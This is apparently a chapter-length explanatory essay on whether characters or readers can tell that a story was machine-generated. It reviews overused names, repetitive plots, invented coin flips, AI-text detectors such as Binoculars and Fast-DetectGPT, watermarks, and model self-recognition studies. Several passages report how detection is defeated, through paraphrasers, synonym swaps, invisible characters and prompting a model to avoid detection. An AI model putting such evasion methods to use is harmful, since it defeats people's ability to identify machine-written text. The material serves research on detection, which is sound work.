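Banning a model's most common names mostly leads it to overuse others. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B, which normally left its characters unnamed, named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine under the ban. Across the models, the share of English-language characters with a name in the US records fell from 52% to 20%. Characters in a village full of Zorvaths have more reason to doubt that they are in the real world than characters in a village with a single Elias, although fantasy novelists also invent such names.

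Names can also repeat within one story, and a character can notice this without outside knowledge. Mozo Quesada and colleagues put the rate of such repeats at 4.3% before any countermeasure. Novelists usually avoid giving two characters the same first name because it confuses readers, so two unrelated Eliases on one quay are mild evidence against a human novelist. But many people in real villages share a first name, so the repeat doesn't much help the harbourmaster tell a real harbour from a sampled one.

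### Plots that come out the same way

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and sampled 100 continuations at a temperature of 1. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18. Sixteen used a bakery as a landmark.

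To measure this more generally, the researchers cut a story at successive points, had a model write 20 new continuations from each cut, and asked GPT-4 how many contained a plot element like the one in the original. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from cut $j$ that contain something like passage $i$, the passage's score is

$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j<i}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j<i}\lambda^{j}}$$

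With $\lambda=0.9$, earlier cuts count for more. The score resembles the surprise of a token but applies to events, so rewording a passage barely changes it. In one human-written story, the residents of a building all find notes under their doors that say "DUCK!". The crowd's growing curiosity scored 3.00, while the ending, in which the last neighbour holds up a note that says "Goose", scored 13.82.

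Across 100 stories, those written by people scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. The models also repeated each other's plots. Using GPT-4's continuations to score LLaMA-3's stories raised their average score by only 0.6 or 1.6 points, depending on the type of story, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and people was more than 6 points.

These are old models, but newer ones still write recognisable plots. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a prompt for each of 10,272 human short stories and had five recent models write from it. They then trained a classifier to separate human from generated stories using choices about plot, time and character, but not style. It scored 93.2 out of 100, averaged across the two groups. The generated stories tended to explain their themes, follow a single tidy plot and let the protagonist's choices decide the ending.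 Human stories jumped around in time more and left the protagonist's choices more morally ambiguous.

A character could notice some of these choices. The harbourmaster can't hear a narrator explain the moral or tell that the text presents his life in chronological order, since he lives it in that order anyway. He can notice that his troubles always end when he makes a decision, or that he learns everything important through gossip, a device Russell and colleagues found typical of GPT-5.4. But human novelists also write tidy plots, and people in real life often believe that their own decisions settled matters.

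### Who recognises the habits

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well people can identify generated non-fiction. Five readers who regularly used language models for writing judged 300 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Four readers with little such experience judged a set of 60 articles. They identified 57% of the generated articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for generated, which is close to guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

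The five experts were chosen for their skill, so their result shows how well people can detect machine-written text rather than how well regular chatbot users usually do. One had stood out in a pilot study. The researchers found the other four by testing ten professional writers and editors, first on five difficult articles and then on the full set of 60, and kept only those who got at least 90% right. Even so, one expert caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, and none after the researchers had told the model how to avoid detection, because this expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

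Word choice came up in 53% of the experts' explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Names were also a good clue, but only one of the five experts noticed it. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, usually as an invented source. Unlike Elara, these names are common, as one would expect if training had simply sharpened an existing preference.

The evidence is too weak to show whether beginners find generated text easier or harder to spot in fiction. In a pilot with stories from Reddit, inexperienced readers identified 62.5% of the generated stories, but many of their clues were superficial, such as capital letters and "u" for "you" in the human stories.

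### The stories a character has not read

Names and plot turns are facts of the story world, so a character can observe them without seeing the page, but he has trouble comparing them with those in other generated stories. In one continuation of Kafka's story, a policeman tells the man to take the second left. This is an ordinary direction, and it becomes evidence of machine sampling only when compared with the other 99 continuations, but the man exists in just one. Xu and colleagues make the same point about readers, to whom a generated story may seem original until they have seen many more from the same model.

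A character could also know that language models often use certain names without having noticed the pattern first-hand. Someone in a story set in 2026 might have read that Elara is one of them, then meet an Elara and infer that a model is generating the text. But people usually start discussing a model's most common names after they have used it, so its training data may instead cover the names that earlier models used. A character in a story set in 1880 couldn't know any of this without an anachronism.

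The Assistant in a chat log can more easily check for repetition. If a user asks it for ten stories in a row and four of them have a lighthouse, it can count them. But the earlier stories are in its context and affect the later ones, since the model may copy them or avoid repeating itself. Ten stories in one chat therefore don't show what ten separate chats would produce.

A character who can't compare its story with others can partly make up for this by looking for repeated names in a large cast. A registrar who records every birth in a port could find that a fifth of the babies are named Elias, although fashion or a popular local saint would also explain that.

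### Dice and coins

Random choices avoid much of the comparison problem, because a character already knows how fair coins and dice behave. If the harbourmaster draws a numbered ticket from a drum of 100, each number has a 1% chance in a fair draw. A model with InstructGPT's bias towards 63 would make that number come up 36 times as often. He doesn't know which number to suspect, so he could infer nothing from one 63, but several from separate drums would be suspicious.

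A coin flipped in a generated text can be unfair even though a program draws every token at random, because the model sets the probabilities for each draw. The model predicts what a list of coin flips looks like, and its predictions depend on the flips already in the context. If it gave "heads" and "tails" exactly 50% each at every flip, the coin would be as fair as a real one, and its results would carry no evidence of machine sampling. Temperature changes the size of the bias. If a model gives a switch from heads to tails, or back, a probability of 70% at temperature 1, the probability is 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2.

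Take 70% as the assumed rate for invented flips; it isn't a measurement of any current model. Fair flips switch 50% of the time. Each switch then multiplies the odds in favour of invention by $0.7/0.5=1.4$, and each repeat multiplies them by $0.3/0.5=0.6$. If the flips really are invented, the average evidence per transition is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.082\ \text{nats}$$

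where a nat is the unit of evidence when one uses natural logarithms. Twenty flips have 19 transitions and give a factor of about $e^{1.56}\approx 5$. A hundred flips have 99 and give about 3,500. Individual runs vary widely. With 14 switches in 19 transitions, the factor is 8.6, but with 10 it is 0.29, which slightly favours a fair coin.

Dice allow a similar test. A fair die repeats its previous number one time in six. If invented rolls did so only 5% of the time, each transition would give 0.064 nats of evidence on average, and 100 rolls would typically give a likelihood ratio of about 580 in favor of invention.

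A loaded coin can't explain an excess of switches between heads and tails. If the flips are independent and each lands heads with probability $h$, the coin switches with probability $2h(1-h)$, which is never more than 50%. The harbourmaster has to watch the flips himself, because a lazy clerk in a real harbour could have made up the results in a ledger. The text must also give each result, because a total such as 52 heads in 100 flips doesn't show how often the coin switched.

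The clerk points to the main limit of the test. Psychologists have long known that people who invent coin flips also switch too often, because long runs don't look random to them. A novelist who makes up a hundred flips will probably make the same mistake. Suppose people switch 60% of the time, which is roughly what many experiments have found. The average evidence for the model over the novelist is then only

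$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 0.022\ \text{nats}$$

per transition. After 100 flips that makes a factor of about 8, compared with 3,500 against a fair coin. If people and the model switched equally often, the factor would be 1 however long the harbourmaster kept watching.

Fair coin flips don't rule out a machine either. A model that can run code can call a random number generator and copy the results into the story, just as a novelist can toss a real coin.

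## The measurements that AI-text detectors use

Software for detecting machine-written text often runs a language model over the text and compares each token with the model's predictions for that position. The harbourmaster could test coin flips in a similar way because he knew how a fair coin behaves. Other detectors learn to distinguish human from machine-written text using large sets of labelled examples.

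A detector gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts above it. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, so a detector that flags 70% of machine texts and 1% of human ones has a ratio of 70. Researchers also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one near 0 means the detector almost always scores the human text higher.

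### Surprise and rank

The simplest score is the average surprise of a text's $n$ tokens:

$$\bar s=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token's rank is its position when the model sorts all possible tokens by probability. In the example of the lady's bag, "purse" has rank 1 and "phone" has rank 4. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented an early tool that colours each word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Low temperatures and truncation favour likely words, so generated text should be mostly green and yellow.

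In the GLTR tests, human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did. A classifier that used word ranks reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. Colouring words by rank also helped 35 students detect generated text, raising their accuracy from 54% to 72%. These figures are now outdated, since the generated texts came from GPT-2 and a Washington Post system for writing up sports and election results.

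Both measurements need only a *forward pass*, a run of the network that turns the context into probabilities for the next token. The model runs a forward pass for every token it generates, so surprise, rank and entropy could all be computed as it writes, but none of them is added to the context.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a passage with slightly different versions of itself. Their method hides pairs of words until about 15% of the passage is missing, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After about 100 such rewrites, the method calculates how far the passage's log probability exceeds the average for the rewrites:

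$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[\log p(\tilde x)\right]$$

where $\tilde x$ is a rewrite. If a model chose the words, most changes should replace them with something it likes less, so $d$ should be positive. A change to human text may raise or lower the probability, so $d$ should be near zero.

Comparing a text's log probability with that of its rewrites gave an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles across five older models, while average log probability alone gave 0.83. On stories the scores were 0.97 and 0.95, so the rewrites added little for fiction. The rewrites are also unavailable during ordinary generation, because no second model produces them and the generating model doesn't score them.

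Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the rewrites. Their method keeps the text fixed and asks, at each position, how the actual token compares with the others that could have gone there. When one model both proposes the alternatives and scores them, the result is

$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_t (H_t-s_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise of the actual token, $H_t$ is the entropy of the prediction and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprise across the possible tokens. In the bag example, "purse" adds $0.89-0.42=0.47$ to the numerator, while "phone" adds $0.89-4.42=-3.53$.

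This version takes one forward pass and ran 340 times faster than DetectGPT. Everything it uses is available during generation, so in principle a network could compute a similar measurement of its own text while generating it.

### Two models and an astrophysicist capybara

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of measuring surprise alone. If a user asks a language model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the word "capybara" is unsurprising given the request. But a detector given only the answer measures high surprise, because a capybara studying black holes is unusual out of context, and it labels the text as human-written.

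Their method, Binoculars, divides the surprise of the text by the surprise one would expect given how strange the context is. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, write the score as

$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_t\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_v r(v\mid x_{<t})\log q(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

where $q$ and $r$ are two closely related models and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The numerator is the surprise of the actual tokens to $q$. The denominator is the surprise that $q$ would have on average if $r$ were choosing each token. In strange contexts both numbers rise, so the ratio changes less than the surprise does. The capybara text, which GPT-4 wrote, scored 0.73. Binoculars counts anything below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified the text correctly.

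Hans and colleagues reported in 2024 that Binoculars detected over 90% of samples from ChatGPT and other models at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Binoculars has performed less well in later tests.

Generation normally involves only one model, so there is no second set of predictions. If $r$ and $q$ are the same model, the denominator becomes the entropy, and the score is surprise divided by entropy, which needs only a forward pass. The generator also has an advantage over an outside detector because the prompt is in its context, so its predictions can take into account a request for a capybara.

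### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a network that learns from texts labelled "human" or "machine". It produces a number $f(x)$ for a text and converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{machine}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the labels. These probabilities also depend on the mix of training texts. If half of those texts were machine-written, a well-trained classifier's output of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Someone who thinks only one text in 100 is machine-written should then put the probability at about 8%.

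Dubois and colleagues trained and tested such a classifier on 2,000 human texts and their generated counterparts, using half for each. Llama-3.2-3B produced the generated texts at 37 settings. When the training set mixed all the settings, accuracy was at least 95% on each of them. But average accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from another source, because the classifier had learned more about the original collection of human texts than about how human and machine writing differ.

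A model doesn't have the labelled collection or the classifier available during generation. Its own training data may have taught it similar distinctions, but finding out would take experiments on the model. An Assistant with tools could also send its chat log to a detector and read the result, which would be ordinary evidence in its context.

### Accuracy in recent tests

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared nine detectors on a public collection of texts from eight domains and eleven generators. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The table gives the share of machine texts that seven of the detectors caught.

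| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using GPT-Neo | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde, which treats token probabilities as a time series | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Average log rank | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| Average log probability | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR, a trained classifier | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa, a trained classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

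For unaltered text, a flag from Binoculars therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 74, compared with about 21 for a flag based on average log probability. The collection dates from 2024, so results may differ for newer models.

The paraphrases came from DIPPER, a model built for rewriting text. They reduced detection by all nine detectors, but not by much for the best ones. Paraphrasers designed to avoid detection reduce it far more, and Shill and Nandi cite one that cut the average detection rate at this false-positive level to 0.1%. The synonym test replaced about a fifth of the words in each text. This reduces detection most for methods based on probability, because generated text consists largely of words to which a model assigns high probability, and a synonym is usually less probable.

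False positives can also rise sharply when someone alters a human text without changing how it looks. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human writing, and a detector using average log probability then flagged 98% of it. Removing those characters restored the original false positive rate. A ratio of 21 holds only for texts like those used to set the threshold.

Short texts cause a similar problem. At 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while Binoculars' rate hardly changed. RADAR's rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length, so it was only 1.2 times as likely to flag a machine-generated text as a human one.

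*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains one cause of false positives. The scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter, so more of them cross a fixed threshold. As a rough calculation, if the score is an average over independent tokens and is normally distributed, going from 200 tokens to 20 multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A threshold that only 1% of the 200-token human texts exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, but only 0.74 above the average for the 20-token texts, so about 23% of those would exceed it. The paper proposes that a detector give no verdict when a text is too short. It also cites a 2026 study of 13 detectors on more than 135,000 pairs of documents, in which false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

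Commercial detectors can do better on the texts that matter to their customers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false-positive rates when the researchers counted only "AI" verdicts. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

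The same two products have trouble detecting text from base models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had models continue human-written passages from their first sentences. GPTZero and Pangram gave continuations from the base version of Llama-3-8B average probabilities of 96.7% and 98.8% of being human. For the post-trained version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. Qwen3-8B showed a similar gap. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to traces of post-training than to anything all machine text has in common.

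So a verdict of "human" is weak evidence about whether a base model sampled a story. Janus's GPT-3 stories, in which characters began to suspect they were in a simulation, predate the post-training that these detectors respond to. Nobody seems to have run those stories through GPTZero or Pangram, but both could well fail to flag a text even if a reader would immediately notice a phone in a scene set in 1880.

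### When the generator judges its own text

Suppose the model that wrote a text also measures its surprise. At temperature 1 without truncation, the program draws token $v$ with exactly the probability $p(v)$ that the model gave it. The expected surprise is then

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t]=\sum_v p(v)\,(-\log p(v))=H_t$$

which is the definition of entropy. G. and Lindsey use this equality as the baseline for their measurements of surprise. Individual tokens may be more or less surprising than expected, but the differences cancel out over a long text. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that the average surprise of a model's own text converges to its average entropy, without assuming that tokens are independent.

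On average, the surprisal of a model's own text therefore equals the entropy of the model's probabilities. Other settings break this equality because the program no longer samples from the model's original probabilities. The table below shows the effect for the lady's bag example. In every row, the surprisal of the next token is calculated from the original probabilities, which have an entropy of 0.89.

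| How the program draws the token | Expected surprise | Surprise divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 2 | 1.31 | 1.48 |

One token can't distinguish these settings, since "purse" is the most likely draw in all of them, but a hundred similar choices could. At temperature 1, the average surprise over 100 independent draws has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so an average of 0.57 would be roughly four standard deviations below the expected value. Text sampled at temperature 0.5 is therefore more predictable than the model's temperature-1 probabilities imply. If the model had also scored the text at temperature 0.5, the average surprise would again have matched the entropy.

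In practice, the entropy also changes. When G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web texts, its entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 but declined over the course of the text at lower temperatures, as unsurprising tokens built up in the context. A network comparing surprise with entropy would therefore be using a baseline that its own earlier tokens had shifted.

Dubois and colleagues came close to this special case because they scored the text with the model that generated it, Llama-3.2-3B, and with that model's post-trained version. They report *perplexity*, the exponential of average surprise.

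| Text | Average perplexity | AUROC of Binoculars | AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.3 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 38.1 | – | – |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Human text is about as predictable as text generated at temperatures between 0.9 and 1.0. Text generated at lower temperatures is more predictable than human writing, and text generated at higher temperatures is more surprising. At temperature 1.1, Binoculars still separates human and generated text almost perfectly, but it labels them the wrong way round because it classifies surprising text as human. A second threshold for extremely surprising text would fix this. Human and generated text overlap more near temperature 1. With top-k at 1,000, which barely truncates, Binoculars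 had an AUROC of 0.64.

The perplexity of 38.1 at temperature 1 doesn't contradict the equality. A few bad draws can lead a small model into passages where it spreads probability over many possible next words, so its entropy is high too. A handful of such texts can raise the average perplexity a great deal. The researchers also removed the prompts before scoring, so the texts were scored with less context than they were generated with.

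In the original Fast-DetectGPT results, Bao and colleagues report typical scores of around 3 for machine text and around 0 for human text. By the equality above, the machine text should also have scored around 0 if the judge had generated it by plain sampling at temperature 1 and had seen the same context. Something must have raised the score, such as truncation or a difference between the judge and the generating model. The score partly measures how the text was sampled, and a model sampled at temperature 1 can't rely on it to recognise its own writing.

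Two other comparisons might still work. The first is based on the overall level of surprise, which can be very low throughout a text even when it exactly matches the expected level, as tends to happen in answers from post-trained models. The second compares the text's surprise under two models. In a simplified case with independent tokens, Mudireddy and colleagues show that a long text has lower surprise under the model that generated it than under a different one. But generating the text supplies only the first of these two numbers.

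### How reliable any detector can be

The methods above might fail because they are crude, or because human and machine texts are too similar for any method to separate. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) gives a limit that applies to every possible detector. The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

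The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the TV. Averaging that best possible detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey, states as

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+TV-\frac{TV^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between human and machine texts is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most $0.5+0.2-0.02=0.68$. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would identify at most 21% of machine texts, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of at most 21.

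Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the distance shrinks as models improve, which would make detection steadily harder. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that the trend had to continue. DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models available to them, and they suggested that training on human feedback might weaken the link between a model's ability and its closeness to human text. Xu and colleagues' results support this suggestion, since the post-trained models were easier to detect.

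The main reply to the bound is that small differences add up when a detector has more samples, such as more sentences from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) shows that the TV between collections of human and machine samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the two sources are identical.

Suppose that 60% of a model's sentences have some feature, compared with 40% of a person's, and that sentences are independent. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.2 for one sentence. For 25 sentences it is about 0.69, which raises the upper limit on a detector's AUROC to 0.95. For 100 sentences it is about 0.96, and the limit is above 0.99. A detector could get most of this benefit by counting the sentences with the feature.

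The two results are compatible, because Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to whatever amount of text the detector receives. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review, reports a theoretical claim that around 500 words should be enough for detection even when the distance per sample is very small. That seems optimistic for fiction, because sentences in a story depend on one another, and 100 of them carry less evidence than 100 independent ones. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), another survey, notes that the theory also covers dependent samples, but that paraphrasing can make detection difficult again.

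The best possible detector in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof compares the probability that the machine would produce a text with the probability that a person would. A forward pass gives the first probability, but nobody knows the second. A language model's own estimate of human writing can't fill the gap, because the detector depends on the errors in that estimate. A model can calculate how likely it was to write a given diary, but it would need a separate and better model of how people write diaries to turn this into a likelihood ratio.

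### Watermarks

A developer can also make text detectable on purpose. A *watermark* is a pattern, determined by a secret key, that the sampling program adds as it draws tokens. Suppose the key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary is marked at each step, and the program slightly favours marked tokens. About half the tokens in human text will be marked by chance, or about 100 in a text of 200 tokens. A watermarked text of the same length might have 130. Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach 130 by chance, so the key's owner has far stronger evidence than any detector in the table above can give.

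This simple scheme changes the model's probabilities, so someone without the key might notice, after studying many samples, that certain tokens follow others too often. The computer scientists Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed in 2023 that a watermark can avoid this.

Their undetectable watermark uses the random numbers that sampling already needs. At temperature 1, a program can choose what the lady takes out of her bag by drawing a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.657 gives "purse", 0.657 to 0.899 gives "gloves", 0.899 to 0.988 gives "watch", and anything higher gives "phone". The watermark keeps these ranges but replaces the random numbers with the output of a *pseudorandom function*, a formula that produces fixed numbers from a secret key. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, so each token still appears to have its usual probability. The owner of the key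 can recalculate the numbers and check whether the tokens match them more closely than would be expected by chance.

Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked text from the same model's ordinary output. A test is efficient if its running time stays practical as the key grows, which rules out trying every possible key. This guarantee assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result of any efficient test run without the key is almost equally likely with or without the watermark, so the likelihood ratio between those two cases is about 1.

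The total variation distance can still be large, because it includes differences that no efficient test could find. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their bound can be close to 1 for watermarked text. Someone with the watermark's key can then detect the text almost perfectly, but the high bound doesn't help anyone else in practice.

The guarantee is only that someone without the key can't distinguish a model's watermarked text from its unwatermarked text. It doesn't cover how closely either resembles human writing. Loops, anachronisms and the name Elias remain visible, and detectors such as Binoculars work as well as before. The model normally lacks the key too. The sampling program holds it, and the network receives only the chosen tokens, so neither the network nor a character in its story can check for the watermark.

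This kind of watermark also requires that sampling could plausibly select different tokens. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the watermark has none to replace. In a loop where every token has a probability of 99.99%, almost any number would select the same token, so even the key's owner would learn very little from two hundred copies of the repeated sentence.

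## Whether models recognise machine text and their own text

A network could in principle run a simple detector on its own text using surprise and entropy, but it may not use either. Researchers have studied how certain a model is when it reads a text and what it answers when asked who wrote it, and the two often don't match.

### Reading its own answers

G. and Lindsey report that the entropy of post-trained models is three to four times lower on self-generated text than on text from elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 nats in its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. The exponential of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, which is about one at a typical point in the model's own reply and nearly six on a web page.

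A web page differs from a chat reply in author, subject and layout, and any of these could raise the entropy, so G. and Lindsey ran a controlled comparison. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes and how to make a good cup of coffee. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If Llama's prose were simply easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

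The gap is much smaller than the headline contrast suggests. It was near zero among models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.1 to 0.4 nats among those with about 70 billion. The larger gap cuts the effective number of options by 10% to 33%.

Llama processed the answers formatted as the Assistant's reply, as a user's message, and as plain text without any chat format. Its own answers had the lowest entropy in all three formats, but the gap was widest in the Assistant's turn. A story that someone requests in a chat is in that turn while the model writes it, but moves to the user's turn if the user pastes it into a later message.

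The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same answers, but the post-trained Llama had written them, so the base model wasn't reading its own text. G. and Lindsey ran a more direct test with OLMo-3-32B at four stages of training. At each stage, they compared the model's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' answers.

| Stage of OLMo-3-32B | Own text in the Assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat format |
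|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After training on example answers | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy than on other models' text |
| After training on preferences between answers | Lower | Lower |
| After training by reward on checkable tasks | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest further widening |

The base model also showed no gap on its own writing. Its answers were probably less polished than the ones they were compared with, which would raise their entropy and might hide a small effect. Oddly, the gap appears after training on example answers, a stage that doesn't use text the model is producing at the time. A model can apparently come to treat its own text differently without being trained on it.

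The effect persisted when the models played a character. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to be a pirate or a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text in that role. They also had Llama write under eight personas and read the results under each of them. Entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing one, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. These experiments come closest to fiction, but a pirate explaining earthquakes is still one speaker answering a question, and none of the tests used a story with a narrator and a cast.

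### How surprise changes the next prediction

Part of the effect comes from how a network reacts to each new token. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token to it and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens, and the results lay roughly on a straight line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Here $S$ is the surprise of the added token and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction it came from. In the example of the lady's bag, "purse" gives $(0.42-0.89)/0.89\approx-0.53$ and "phone" gives $(4.42-0.89)/0.89\approx 3.97$. Since the slope $a$ is positive, the model's next predictions tend to be more certain after "purse" and much less certain after "phone".

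The slope was similar for a base model on web text, a post-trained model on web text and a post-trained model starting a reply. The constant $\beta$ was near zero in the first two cases but strongly negative in the third. At temperature 1, the surprise of self-generated text equals its entropy on average, so the slope alone can't lower entropy over a long text. That requires either a low temperature or a negative $\beta$. G. and Lindsey measured the negative $\beta$ only at the opening of a reply, when most of the text is still undetermined, so it may partly reflect how much an opening word narrows what can follow.

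Changing the model's internal representation of surprise changes how uncertain its next prediction is. The model also represents that uncertainty, measured as entropy, so a researcher can read it from the model's internal state. But shifting the entropy representation over a range of almost one nat changed the actual entropy by at most 0.06 nats.

Inserted text had a similar effect to surprising tokens. The opening "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, but a model asked to think of a food would probably have picked a different one. With the second request, the post-trained Llama was more uncertain for the rest of its answer, in all eight subjects tested. The base model was less uncertain with the second request, perhaps because it had not already settled on a food and "Haggis is" narrowed the options.

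Whether any of this counts as recognition is debatable. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes the model more confident about Assistant-like text, so such text contains fewer surprises, which lowers the entropy further. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent that it wrote the text. They also say that they don't know how the model works out whether text is its own. On the evidence so far, the signal is better described as familiarity than as a sense of authorship.

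### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Earlier studies asked models directly whether they had written a text. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that several models could identify summaries they had written. In 2025, Christopher Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recognise its own text in a range of tasks, while its base model did poorly. They also found a direction in the network's internal state that they could use to make the model claim or deny that it had written a text, regardless of who wrote it.

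Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, point out that such successes depend on showing the model two texts side by side. When they gave three 8-billion-parameter models a single text and asked whether the model had written it, average accuracy was 39%, 49% and 49%. On a mixture of its own texts and ChatGPT's, Qwen3-8B was right 33% of the time. If the mixture was even, its answers carried some information about authorship, because reversing them would have given the right answer 67% of the time.

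The internal states of these models separated their own texts from others' much better. Zhou and colleagues built a tool that compares a text's internal representation with labelled examples, then edits the network's state to produce the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. But the tool determines which answer the model gives, so the result has the same limit as the classifier for loops.

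Larger commercial models did no better at naming authors. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025) collected texts of about 100 and about 500 words from ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each model to pick the author of each text from a list. Accuracy was 10.3% at one length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. At most five of the ten models ever named themselves.

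Some of the reasons the models gave show why they answered wrongly. They associated good prose with the best-known developers and expected Chinese models to have odd habits. GPT-5 once ruled itself out because "gpt-5 isn't released yet". Developers finish collecting training data before they release a model, so a model may know less about itself than about its predecessors and can give the wrong name even when the text looks familiar.

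That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly when Bai and colleagues asked them only whether they had written the text, yes or no. Answering "no" every time would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and only 72% on the long ones. Several answered "no" to almost everything, while GLM-4.5 answered "yes" for nearly half the samples.

### The Assistant as a point of comparison

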